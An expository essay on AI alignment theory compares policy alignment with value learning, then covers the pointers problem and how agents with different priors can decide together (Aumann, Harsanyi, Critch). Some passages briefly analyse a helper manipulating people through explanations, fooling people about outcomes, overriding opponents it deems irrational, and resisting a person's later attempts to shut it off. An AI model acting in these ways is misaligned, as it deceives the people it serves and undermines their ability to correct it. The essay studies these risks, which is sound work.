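Suppose the helper's prior is very different from the person's. The helper has a plan that looks excellent given its own prior and the evidence so far, but terrible by the person's prior. There is no time to test who is right, and the plan has no interesting effects in other branches. The value learner carries out the plan, and the policy-aligned helper doesn't.

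The first two cases depend on accepting UDT. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who writes an alignment newsletter, thought a helper that knew the digit should protect him from losing money. He added that if he knew the helper had the digits, he wouldn't want it to pay Omega either. Demski agreed that the case won't convince anyone who thinks one shouldn't pay in a counterfactual mugging.

The third case needs no unusual decision theory. A simple version is the farmer who disagrees with his helper about the climate. Demski recognizes that the case may be unrealistic, because people want a say in big decisions about their future, and a good value learner would know this from their utility function and would have set up safeguards much earlier. But if the case did arise, he thinks the policy-aligned helper would do the right thing.

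### The box with $10 or $1,000

Demski offered Shah a different problem, in which nobody has to give Omega anything. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the helper will take half of the money, and $10 otherwise. The helper can press a button to take all of the money or half of it. The prediction has a short proof, and the helper's prior already contains it.

A value learner knows how much is in the box. Since all of a known amount is better than half, it takes everything, and Omega, having predicted this, has left $10. The person doesn't know the amount and expects $500 if the helper's policy is to take half and $10 if it is to take everything. A policy-aligned helper could therefore take half and come away with $500. (Demski's comment says that this helper might take "all the money", but the argument only makes sense if he meant half, as Shah pointed out.)

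Shah found the set-up suspicious because a helper with a proof of what Omega predicted also has a proof of what it will do itself, which leaves it nothing to decide. Shah also argued that without the proof in its prior, a value learner with a good decision theory would get the $500 too. Demski replied to the first point that the helper might not recognize the proof as about its own behaviour, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. The helper would then know the prediction without knowing what it was going to do, and would treat the two as unrelated.

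Their views on the second point were closer than they seem. Demski agreed that removing the proof would help, but only if the prior kept enough other knowledge for the helper to understand the problem. The helper loses the $500 if the prior contains too much knowledge, and may start bargaining with aliens if it contains too little. He suggested that the person's own prior has about the right amount. This is partly luck in the box problem, because if the person had read the proof as well, a policy-aligned helper would take everything and get $10.

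### Are human beliefs good enough?

The most common complaint about policy alignment was that human beliefs are poor. One commenter wrote that the point of a clever helper is to achieve things the person couldn't foresee, in ways they couldn't think up, so it makes no sense to limit it to the person's existing guesses about which actions are desirable.

Demski's main reply is that a person's prior includes how that person would respond to evidence, so the helper can act on a lot of information that the person doesn't have. It can also search through far more plans than the person could, and judge them by the person's probabilities and utilities. If the person trusts some forecasting method more than their own judgement, the helper can run it and use the results.

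Demski gives the example of a manager who can state her daily planning problems precisely but can't solve them. If she trusts the helper's planning software and wants the answers, the helper runs the software and tells her. If she suspects the software finds plans that solve the problem as stated but cause trouble elsewhere, the helper doesn't use it. Demski admits that this isn't fully satisfactory, because the manager could easily be wrong about which software to trust.

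Another commenter doubted that the helper would tell the manager anything. The commenter's reason was that the manager currently believes any particular answer to a hard problem is unlikely to be right, so she has no reason to want the helper to give it. Demski promised to try to write up a proof. The formula for policy alignment already provides most of the reply, because the manager is judging the event "the helper gives this answer after its search has produced it". If she trusts the search, she expects an answer it produced to be right.

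In Shah's best-known objection, a helper knows the winning lottery number. Shah thought it should buy the ticket even if the person doesn't know that it has this knowledge and would rather it didn't buy one. Demski answered that this depends on whether the person considers the helper's beliefs about lotteries reliable. If so, the person likes the policy of buying tickets when the helper is sure of the number, so the helper buys one. Otherwise, the person has no reason to want the ticket, and Demski thinks a helper shouldn't act in ways that people have good reason to consider unreliable.

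The two rules disagree less about the lottery than they seem to. If a ticket costs $1 and pays $1 million, and the person values money in proportion to the amount, they want the helper to buy it as long as they think its claim to know the number has at least a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The disagreement becomes serious only at higher stakes. If the helper wants to bet $100,000 of the person's savings for a $1 million payout, the person wants it to do so only if they give its claim a probability above 1/10.

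The two rules can agree if the farmer trusts the helper enough to adopt any probability it arrives at. He then wants the helper to act on its own 0.75, which is what a value learner does, provided it has his true utility function. But it now matters which of his two pairs is the true one, since he wants planting at 0.75 under the first and a levee under the second. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because the pairs aren't equivalent as descriptions of what a farmer who trusts the helper completely wants it to do. To find out which pair is true, the helper would have to ask the farmer what it should do if it came to believe that a dry year was 75% likely.

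Shah accepted that policy alignment might be the better target in practice, but he disagreed with Demski about the theory. In *Alignment Newsletter #13* (2018), he gave what he called a strawman of Demski's essay, that it favoured imitation learning, in which a machine copies what people do, over inverse reinforcement learning, in which it infers their goals and pursues them. In the discussion, Demski wrote that people would have no reason to trust an AI whose prior somehow matched the actual universe exactly. They might reasonably conclude that it was overconfident and want to shut it down. Shah answered that he would be happy with such an AI if it also had the true utility function, even if it couldn't justify its beliefs.

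Shah judges a helper by whether the outcome would be good, and Demski by whether the person being helped has good grounds to expect a good outcome. Shah's standard is more natural for somebody who already knows that the helper's prior is right. Nobody in the farmer's position knows that, and a helper with a badly wrong prior would be just as confident.

Shah also worried that a policy-aligned helper would have an incentive to persuade people. If the helper can do better than a person only by explaining its plan until they approve of it, it is aligned to something it can manipulate. The formula gives some protection, because the helper has to judge an explanation by the preferences the person has before hearing it, and few people want to be manipulated. It protects people less if they would welcome an explanation without realizing how misleading it was.

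### The helper still needs beliefs of its own

A helper has to use its own probabilities to estimate the person's prior and utility function, so a helper with a bad prior might seem as dangerous as before.

Demski thinks the danger is different. A policy-aligned helper uses its own beliefs only to work out what the person believes and wants, so it can be very wrong about floods and still build the levee, as long as it knows the farmer wants one. It goes wrong only if it is mistaken about the farmer, and he can often correct such a mistake just by objecting.

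This is an advantage, but uncertainty about the person weakens the proof that any equivalent pair will do. Suppose the helper thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the farmer values the levee at 1 and planting at 0.5, and a 1/2 chance that he values planting at 0.9 and the levee at 0.6. The levee's advantage in the first case is 0.5 and planting's in the second is 0.3, so the levee has the higher average value. Halving both values in the first case leaves the farmer's preferences unchanged, but it reduces the levee's advantage to 0.25, so planting now has the higher average value. The helper has to compare the strength of preferences across different guesses about the farmer, and the farmer's ranking of events doesn't determine how to do that.

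Policy alignment still has to deal with human error. Demski expects people's probabilities to be incoherent, and not only because they can't work out all the consequences of what they know. The helper must then decide which of a person's beliefs are mistakes and which are part of the prior it should respect, just as a value learner must decide which choices are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong's result therefore applies to both rules. They showed that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations aren't enough to separate people's errors from their goals.

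The helper may also receive a huge stream of data, parts of which no person could understand, so the person it acts for would have no opinion about what it should do after seeing those parts. Demski suggests that the helper could choose between short descriptions of its policy instead, but a short computer program can also be impossible to understand.

Demski doubts that a value learner would become policy-aligned by itself, though he isn't sure. It could decide to do so, because if people want a helper to respect their beliefs, that is part of what they value. But it could also cooperate with people indefinitely without ever choosing to change its rule.

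He also hopes, more speculatively, that policy alignment would make a helper more corrigible, meaning more willing to let people correct it or turn it off. A value learner that is confident in its plan can always decide that the people opposing it are being irrational. A policy-aligned helper can believe both that its plan is good and that people would want it to defer to them on principle, though nothing guarantees that it will believe this.

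A commenter who expected both rules to fail in some cases preferred a compromise. The helper would maximize the person's utility according to its own beliefs, but ask for clarification when this would lead it too far from what the person would approve of. In the farmer example, it would ask whenever its own prior was its only reason to plant. It would still need the farmer's true utility function for every decision it made without asking, and it couldn't ask when there was no time. Demski accepted that policy alignment would also have counterexamples, but expected them to be harder to find than those to value learning.

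### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", was surprised that the essay left out what he saw as the most important consideration. He was very unsure what his own prior should be, and would happily change it if given the right answers to several philosophical problems. There might be nothing in it that he would want an AI to learn and use uncritically. He thought that whose probabilities the AI should use depends mostly on what probabilities are. If they are something objective, such as how real each possible world is, he would want the AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct prior. If they measure how much he cares about each world, then perhaps he would want it to learn his.

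The farmer's weight of 1/2 on a flood is almost certainly an opinion. He would explain it by talking about the river and past years, and he would be grateful to a helper with better records. The case may be different for an updateless agent that sends a helper to meet Omega when both know the coin has landed tails. If the helper treats the agent's weight of 1/2 on heads as an outdated opinion and replaces it with zero, the helper will refuse to pay. But the agent wasn't mistaken about the coin. If the agent's weights are a caring measure, the helper has overruled one of the agent's values while trying to correct its beliefs.

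Dai's distinction also determines how serious the problem of equivalent pairs is. If the weights are opinions, the helper should keep the person's utilities and improve the probabilities. To do that, it has to know which pair is the true one, and it can't learn this from ordinary choices. Value learning is therefore hardest to carry out in the cases where Dai would recommend it. If the weights express caring, the helper should keep both the probabilities and the utilities, so it can use any equivalent pair.

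Real people probably have weights of both kinds. Someone may care more about simple worlds than complicated ones and also hold a false belief about the local river, and a helper should treat these differently. The helper may also have trouble finding the "correct" prior, even if probabilities are objective. Dai has pointed out that we know nothing about the process that made our world real, and a helper that tried to discover the right prior would have to start from the one its designers gave it.

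Demski answered that the prior of someone as uncertain as Dai includes that uncertainty, and would change a great deal in response to certain philosophical arguments. A helper that followed this prior would behave very differently if such arguments turned up, and might devote much of its computing power to looking for them. This is a good answer if Dai can recognize a sound argument, but it doesn't help if his standards for judging arguments are part of what is wrong with his prior.

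Demski also admitted that he accepts policy alignment only as far as he accepts UDT, "which is not entirely". His doubt was about mathematical beliefs, which change as an agent does more calculation. It isn't clear that the beliefs from any one stage of this process should be locked in forever, including the beliefs a person holds on the day they switch on their helper. He suspected that the solution involved how much trust in other sources of belief is built into a person's prior.

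Demski was still unsure three years later. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he called the choice of prior a basic problem for UDT. He asked whether realistic agents even have a prior, or only a series of partly coherent belief states.

If people have only such a series, a helper must decide whose beliefs to use even for a single client. It could follow the person as they are at each moment. It would then have no reason to manipulate their future preferences unless they already wanted it to, but it would change course whenever they did. Or it could follow the person as they were when they switched it on, which would make it more consistent, but it might resist the same person's later attempts to turn it off. Demski described these options in 2021 and considered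 both compromises, because nobody can be fully aligned with a person who isn't aligned with themselves.

### Valuing things that exist only in one's own model

Both formulas require the helper to evaluate *u*(*w*) for each world it considers. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this may be impossible, because people's values are about things in their own model of the world, and the helper's model may not contain those things.

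People care about trees, friends and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. People care about the things themselves, not their estimates of them. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily, even though they will never find out.

Wentworth's main example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If the helper's model of the world contains no ghosts, it assigns probabilities to worlds for which her utility function has no value, so the sum for value learning is undefined. If the helper uses her model instead, it can evaluate her utility function, but its predictions will be worse.

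Asking her to judge the results doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and has them rank the worlds. A genocide in a remote country might not appear in most of the pictures. People would give a low rank to the few worlds where they noticed mass graves in a news report, and the AI might learn that they prefer genocides that stay out of the news. If people rank the AI's actions instead, they have to predict what the actions will do, and some actions may not fit into their model at all. Genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into the model of people who lived before modern science.

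For many things in the person's model, the helper can find a counterpart in its own. Trees, for example, follow a pattern that appears all over the Earth, so even an alien with a very different model would discover that studying one tree reveals something about others. Wentworth wants a general method for finding such counterparts and recognizing when none exists. With such a method, a value learner could translate each of its worlds into the person's terms before evaluating it.

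Policy alignment needs less translation, because the person's probabilities and utilities are already about the same worlds. The helper only has to find its own evidence and actions in the person's model. But that model may still make bad predictions, and using it unchanged is the second option in Wentworth's dilemma.

Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) proposes a way between the two. Suppose people want to eliminate depression and think of it as a single hidden condition, but it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI understands each problem but has no concept of depression. It shouldn't aim to convince people that it has cured depression, and it shouldn't fall back on their cruder model either. Demski is also sceptical of translation. There may be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognize this rather than use the least bad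 one.

Demski suggests starting from the perspective of the people who want help, who can believe that someone else understands depression better than they do. He imagines a psychiatrist who also has a doctorate in psychology, a sound grasp of philosophy, and a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Most of us would trust her judgement of how depressed somebody is over our own. Similarly, people could come to believe that an AI's estimates closely follow the true level of depression. The belief has to be about the true level, because an AI that only had to make its estimates agree with theirs could succeed by fooling them.

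Demski therefore proposes that an AI should use whatever models people believe track the things they care about well. The AI predicts using its own knowledge, and people judge, by their own beliefs, whether that knowledge is good enough to act on. In a comment on his essay, Wentworth said he had reached a similar view. The proposal also changes what policy alignment means in practice, because the person's prior is now used mainly to judge other sources of belief, as Demski had suspected in his reply to Dai.

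The ghosts are less of a problem if the person's prior already includes what she would want on learning that there are none, because a policy-aligned helper could then act on those wishes. Demski makes the case harder by supposing that almost everyone the person knows tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and that she explains honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives in these terms. On learning that ghosts don't exist, she might keep all these values without the explanation. She might drop everything she had justified by appealing to ghosts and keep only simple pleasures. Or she might try to work out which values she would have had anyway.

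Her prior may well predict which of these she would do, but she doesn't trust that reaction and wouldn't want a helper to treat it as her real preference. She would want time to think and perhaps some philosophical help. One commenter replied that few people's values depend so heavily on a single belief, and that someone who stops believing in ghosts will usually go on protecting her family. That is probably true of ghosts, but the reply doesn't explain how a helper could recognize the beliefs that a person's values do depend on.

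## What if agents with different priors must decide together?

Two people who share a helper may differ in what they believe as well as in what they want. Suppose Alice and Bob share a robot that will open a box with a cake inside and divide the cake between them. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Each knows what the other thinks, and neither has changed their mind.

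### Agreeing to disagree

Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal.

Let C be everything that is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. Alice might have any of several bodies of evidence consistent with C. It is common knowledge that her probability of red is 0.9, so it must be 0.9 given each of them, and her prior probability of red given C is therefore also 0.9. The same reasoning gives 0.1 for Bob's prior probability of red given C, so Alice and Bob must have started from different priors.

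*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four unstated assumptions that the theorem's proof relies on, including that it is common knowledge that both people update by conditioning on their evidence. Alice and Bob might therefore share a prior and still disagree if Alice suspects that Bob ignores evidence he dislikes.

If those assumptions hold and the priors are opinions, Alice and Bob can't explain their disagreement just by saying they have seen different things. An objective Bayesian would conclude that at least one of them started from a bad prior. A subjective Bayesian could accept both priors as reasonable, although one gives the cake's actual colour a probability of only 10%.

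More shared evidence will usually bring such opinions closer. Suppose four witnesses independently report that the cake is red, and Alice and Bob both think each report is three times as likely if the cake is red as if it isn't. Bob's odds of red rise from 1:9 to 9:1, which is where Alice started. Alice's odds rise to 729:1. Her odds are still 81 times his, but both are now confident that the cake is red. This depends on Alice and Bob agreeing about what a report means. If Bob thinks the witnesses usually lie, each report will move him further from Alice.

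If Alice and Bob are updateless, their priors stay fixed even after the box is open. Both will know the cake's colour, but Alice will still judge their policies by a weight of 0.9 on red, and Bob by a weight of 0.1. Aumann's theorem is about posteriors, so it doesn't rule this out. If the weights are a caring measure, the lasting difference means only that Alice cares more about the red worlds and Bob about the green ones.

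### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known rule for combining preferences applies to people who agree about probabilities. It makes the group's utility function a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group must follow this rule if the group and its members all maximize expected utility and the group satisfies the Pareto principle, which requires it to prefer one option to another if all its members do.

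In outline, the group must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, so its expected utility depends only on theirs. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two, and the same holds for the group. The rule that takes the members' expected utilities to the group's therefore preserves averages, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

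Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that Harsanyi's framework assumes everyone faces the same lotteries and agrees on their probabilities. But people often disagree about policy because their beliefs differ. Everyone may want peace, for example, but disagree about how to achieve it.

### The duel

Gilboa and colleagues describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either could back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting, and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Even at 85%, the duel has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, so they both want to fight.

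By the Pareto principle, the group should also prefer the duel. But if the group adds the two utilities, it gets 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so the duel is worse than no duel whatever probabilities the group uses.

Giving the gentlemen unequal weights helps only if one of them counts for almost nothing. This is true even if the group adopts the first gentleman's 85%. If his utility has weight *a* and the second's has weight *b*, the duel's expected utility for the group is 0.1*a* − 4.1*b*, so the group approves of it only if *a* is more than 41 times *b*. If losing had a utility of −5.6, both would still want to fight, but *a* would have to be more than 461 times *b*. To approve every such duel that both gentlemen want, the group would have to give the second gentleman no weight.

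Hylland and Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that a group can't combine its members' beliefs and values separately while satisfying the Pareto principle and avoiding a dictator, a member whose preferences the group copies. Philippe Mongin proved a version for Savage's theory in 1995. According to Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, fairly weak versions of the Pareto principle lead to a dictator. The strong version also requires the group to side with any member who has a preference when nobody else objects. Even a dictatorship violates this, because it ignores everyone else when the dictator is indifferent. The strong version therefore leads to a contradiction unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities. All these results also need some technical assumptions.

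Mongin then shows that the paradox disappears if utility can depend on the state in any way. The group can respect every unanimous preference by multiplying each member's probability for a state by that member's utility in that state, then adding up the products using fixed weights. But, as with the farmer, such products fit many different priors, so the group no longer has identifiable beliefs. When Mongin uses hypothetical preferences to identify everyone's probabilities, impossibility results return, though under stronger assumptions and only for some of the states. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane also studied the problem with state-dependent utility in 1991.

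Broome proves that, in Jeffrey's theory, a group can satisfy the Pareto principle only if its members all agree about probabilities. His proof needs two strong assumptions. The first is that everyone's utilities are unlimited in both directions. The second is that for any event and any person, there is another event that is equally good for that person and neutral for everyone else. Broome finds the second assumption implausible, since it requires an event that is as bad as a nuclear war for one person but neutral for everyone else. He gives examples in which the theorem fails when either assumption is missing.

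### Weights that shift with what is observed

Alice and Bob can still choose a good policy for their robot despite the impossibility results. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one of them without being worse for the other. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows what such a policy looks like when the parties have different beliefs.

Plot each policy as a point showing its expected utility for Alice and for Bob, each calculated with their own probabilities. If the robot can choose between policies at random, it can also reach every point on the line between any two of them, so the points form a shape with no dents. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this shape, and it therefore maximizes

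*w*₁ × EU₁(π) + *w*₂ × EU₂(π)

for some weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, neither of them negative. We can split each expected utility into one part for each observation *o*, just as we did for the pump buyer:

Σ [*w*₁ × P₁(*o*) × EU₁(π(*o*) | *o*) + *w*₂ × P₂(*o*) × EU₂(π(*o*) | *o*)]

The robot can maximize each term separately, as the buyer could. After seeing *o*, it gives Alice's utility the weight *w*₁ × P₁(*o*) and Bob's the weight *w*₂ × P₂(*o*). Whoever thought the observation more likely gains influence over both what the robot tries to achieve and what it expects to happen. If Alice and Bob gave the observation the same probability, their relative weights don't change, and Harsanyi's weighted sum follows as a special case.

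Suppose Alice and Bob value cake in proportion to the amount, and their starting weights are equal:

| Colour of the cake | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Who gets the cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | Alice |
| Green | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | Bob |

Each expects 0.9 of a cake from this policy, compared with 0.5 from halving the cake. Neither cares about the colour for its own sake, but the robot has to take it into account to settle what amounts to a bet between them.

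If utility is proportional to the amount of cake, a robot with fixed equal weights might choose the same policy by luck, because it is indifferent between all ways of dividing the cake. In Critch's version, half a cake has utility 20 and a whole one 30. The bet gives each person an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from halving the cake. A robot with fixed equal weights always halves the cake, since 20 + 20 is more than 30. If the fixed weights are unequal enough, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour, so no fixed weights give both people an expected utility of 27.

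The result doesn't determine the starting weights. If Alice's weight were above 0.9 in the first version, she would get the cake whatever its colour, which is also Pareto-optimal. Critch leaves the choice of weights to bargaining, and notes that the parties might have reason to misreport their beliefs.

The robot behaves like a single agent that is unsure whether Alice's beliefs and utilities are correct or Bob's are. When it sees a red cake, it becomes more confident in Alice's beliefs and also in her utilities. Critch calls this interpretation a bit unnatural, because it ties what is true to what is worth pursuing. An observer who assumed that the robot had one set of goals might conclude that it likes to see Alice eat red cakes and Bob eat green ones.

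### Is the deal sound?

Alice and Bob together expect 1.8 cakes from a box that contains one. If their priors are beliefs, this is suspicious. If they shared a probability *p* of red, Alice would expect *p* of a cake and Bob 1 − *p*, so they couldn't both expect more than half.

With Critch's utilities, the bet can also do harm. An outsider who thinks red and green equally likely expects each person to get 15 from the bet and 20 from halving the cake. At any other shared probability, one person might gain from the bet, but the other would lose more.

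Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, count a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for everybody. They argue that voluntary trade based on different tastes is widely accepted because tastes can't be wrong, whereas trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean somebody is mistaken. The cake deal fails their test. So does the duel, because one gentleman prefers to fight only if his probability of winning is above 5/6, and the other only if that same probability is below 1/6.

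Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, goes further, arguing that agreement on what to do has no force for a group unless the members also agree on their reasons. His argument doesn't assume that anyone is irrational, since two people can each have good reasons for wanting the same thing even if those reasons are incompatible.

One could reply that Alice and Bob are adults who know each other's opinions, and that refusing them the bet leaves both worse off by their own standards. This is a good reason to let them bet their own cake, but a weaker reason for a government to rely on such an agreement. Gilboa and colleagues (2004) make a similar distinction. They don't claim that the duel shouldn't take place, only that society shouldn't justify it by the gentlemen's agreement.

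That paper proposes that the group should respect unanimity only when everyone agrees about the probabilities involved. The group's utilities and probabilities are then each a weighted sum of its members'. With equal weights and Critch's utilities, the group gives red a probability of 1/2 and halves the cake, even though both members would rather bet.

Even agreement about probabilities can be misleading. Suppose a lamp lights exactly when two hidden switches are in the same position. Alice has seen that the first is up, and Bob has seen that the second is up. Both think the lamp has a 1/2 chance of lighting, but if they pooled what they have seen, they would know it will light. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this problem, which Mongin and Pivato call complementary ignorance.

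Other economists require the group to respect unanimity when its members have the same tastes, and let it keep a set of priors instead of choosing one. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that every prior in the group's set must then be a weighted average of its members' priors.

If the priors are beliefs, the deal may also be hard to enforce. After hearing the four witnesses, Bob expects only a tenth of a cake from the deal and would rather split the cake in half. Once the box is open, whoever gets nothing would also prefer half. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) recognizes this problem and suggests that contracts which settle such bets openly might appeal to both sides, provided both still honour them afterwards.

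If the weights are a caring measure, the deal is a trade between worlds. Alice cares nine times as much about the red worlds as about the green ones, so she gives up her share of the green cakes in return for Bob's share of the red ones. Neither Alice nor Bob has to be mistaken. The total of 1.8 isn't a contradiction, because it adds amounts of cake that two people weight differently. On this reading, the argument that tastes can't be wrong supports the deal.

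An updateless Alice would also honour it. When she sees a green cake, she knows she will get nothing, but by her fixed weights the policy is still worth 0.9 and halving the cake only 0.5. She hands over the cake for the same reason she would pay Omega. She would do so even if her weights measured how real each world is rather than how much she cares about it.

The caring reading also matters for what Broome calls the "ex post" approach, in which the group respects unanimous preferences about final outcomes but not about gambles. The reason is that democracy may require the group to follow people's wants and not their beliefs. If Alice's weights are a caring measure, a group that ignores them ignores part of what she wants.

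### Does adding the vectors work?

Demski has suggested an easier way to combine preferences, although he said he hadn't worked it out in detail. In terms of the vector picture, he proposed averaging the (P, Q) arrows of all the agents in a coalition. Averaging gives the same ranking as adding, so the value of event A to the coalition is

V(A) = [P₁(A) × V₁(A) + P₂(A) × V₂(A)] / [P₁(A) + P₂(A)]

To apply this to the cake, let A be the event that the cake is red and the robot gives it to Alice. If Alice and Bob agree on how likely the robot is to choose each division once it has seen the colour, that probability cancels out. The formula then weights Alice's utility by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, as in Critch's result with equal starting weights. The lengths of the arrows already include the shift in weights, so no separate rule is needed.

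The method can fail if the two agents give the available options different probabilities. Suppose Alice and Bob must choose between X, Y and Z, and at first they agree about how likely they are to choose each one:

| Option | Probability for both | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Value to the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Y | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Z | 0.5 | −0.25 | −3.05 | −1.65 |

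Alice, Bob and the coalition all prefer Y. Now apply a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation to Alice's numbers, multiplying each probability by 1 + V and dividing each value by the same amount. Her probability for Y becomes 0.375 and its value becomes 1/3, while nothing changes for X. She still ranks every event as before. But the coalition's value for Y is now

(0.375 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 3.1) / (0.375 + 0.25) = 1.44

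and X is still worth 1.5. The coalition therefore chooses X, although both of its members prefer Y.

The rotation made Y more likely in Alice's numbers than in Bob's, so her lower values get more weight in the average for Y than in the average for X. Adding the members' values for each option, instead of their arrows, avoids this failure. Rotation never changes the order of Alice's values, so any sum with positive weights still ranks Y above X.

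A proof by Broome supports the part of Demski's suggestion about Q. If the certain event has value 0 for everyone, then under fairly mild assumptions the Q of any group satisfying the Pareto principle must be a weighted sum of its members' Qs. There is no matching result for P. In one of Broome's examples, two people agree about every probability, but a group that respects all their unanimous preferences has different probabilities, and no rotation can make them match.

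In another of his examples, two people have different beliefs that no rotation can reconcile, and the group's P and Q are simple averages of theirs. This group respects every unanimous preference, so averaging arrows can succeed even when people disagree about probabilities. But the example is a special case, because the difference between Q and P for any given event is the same for both people.
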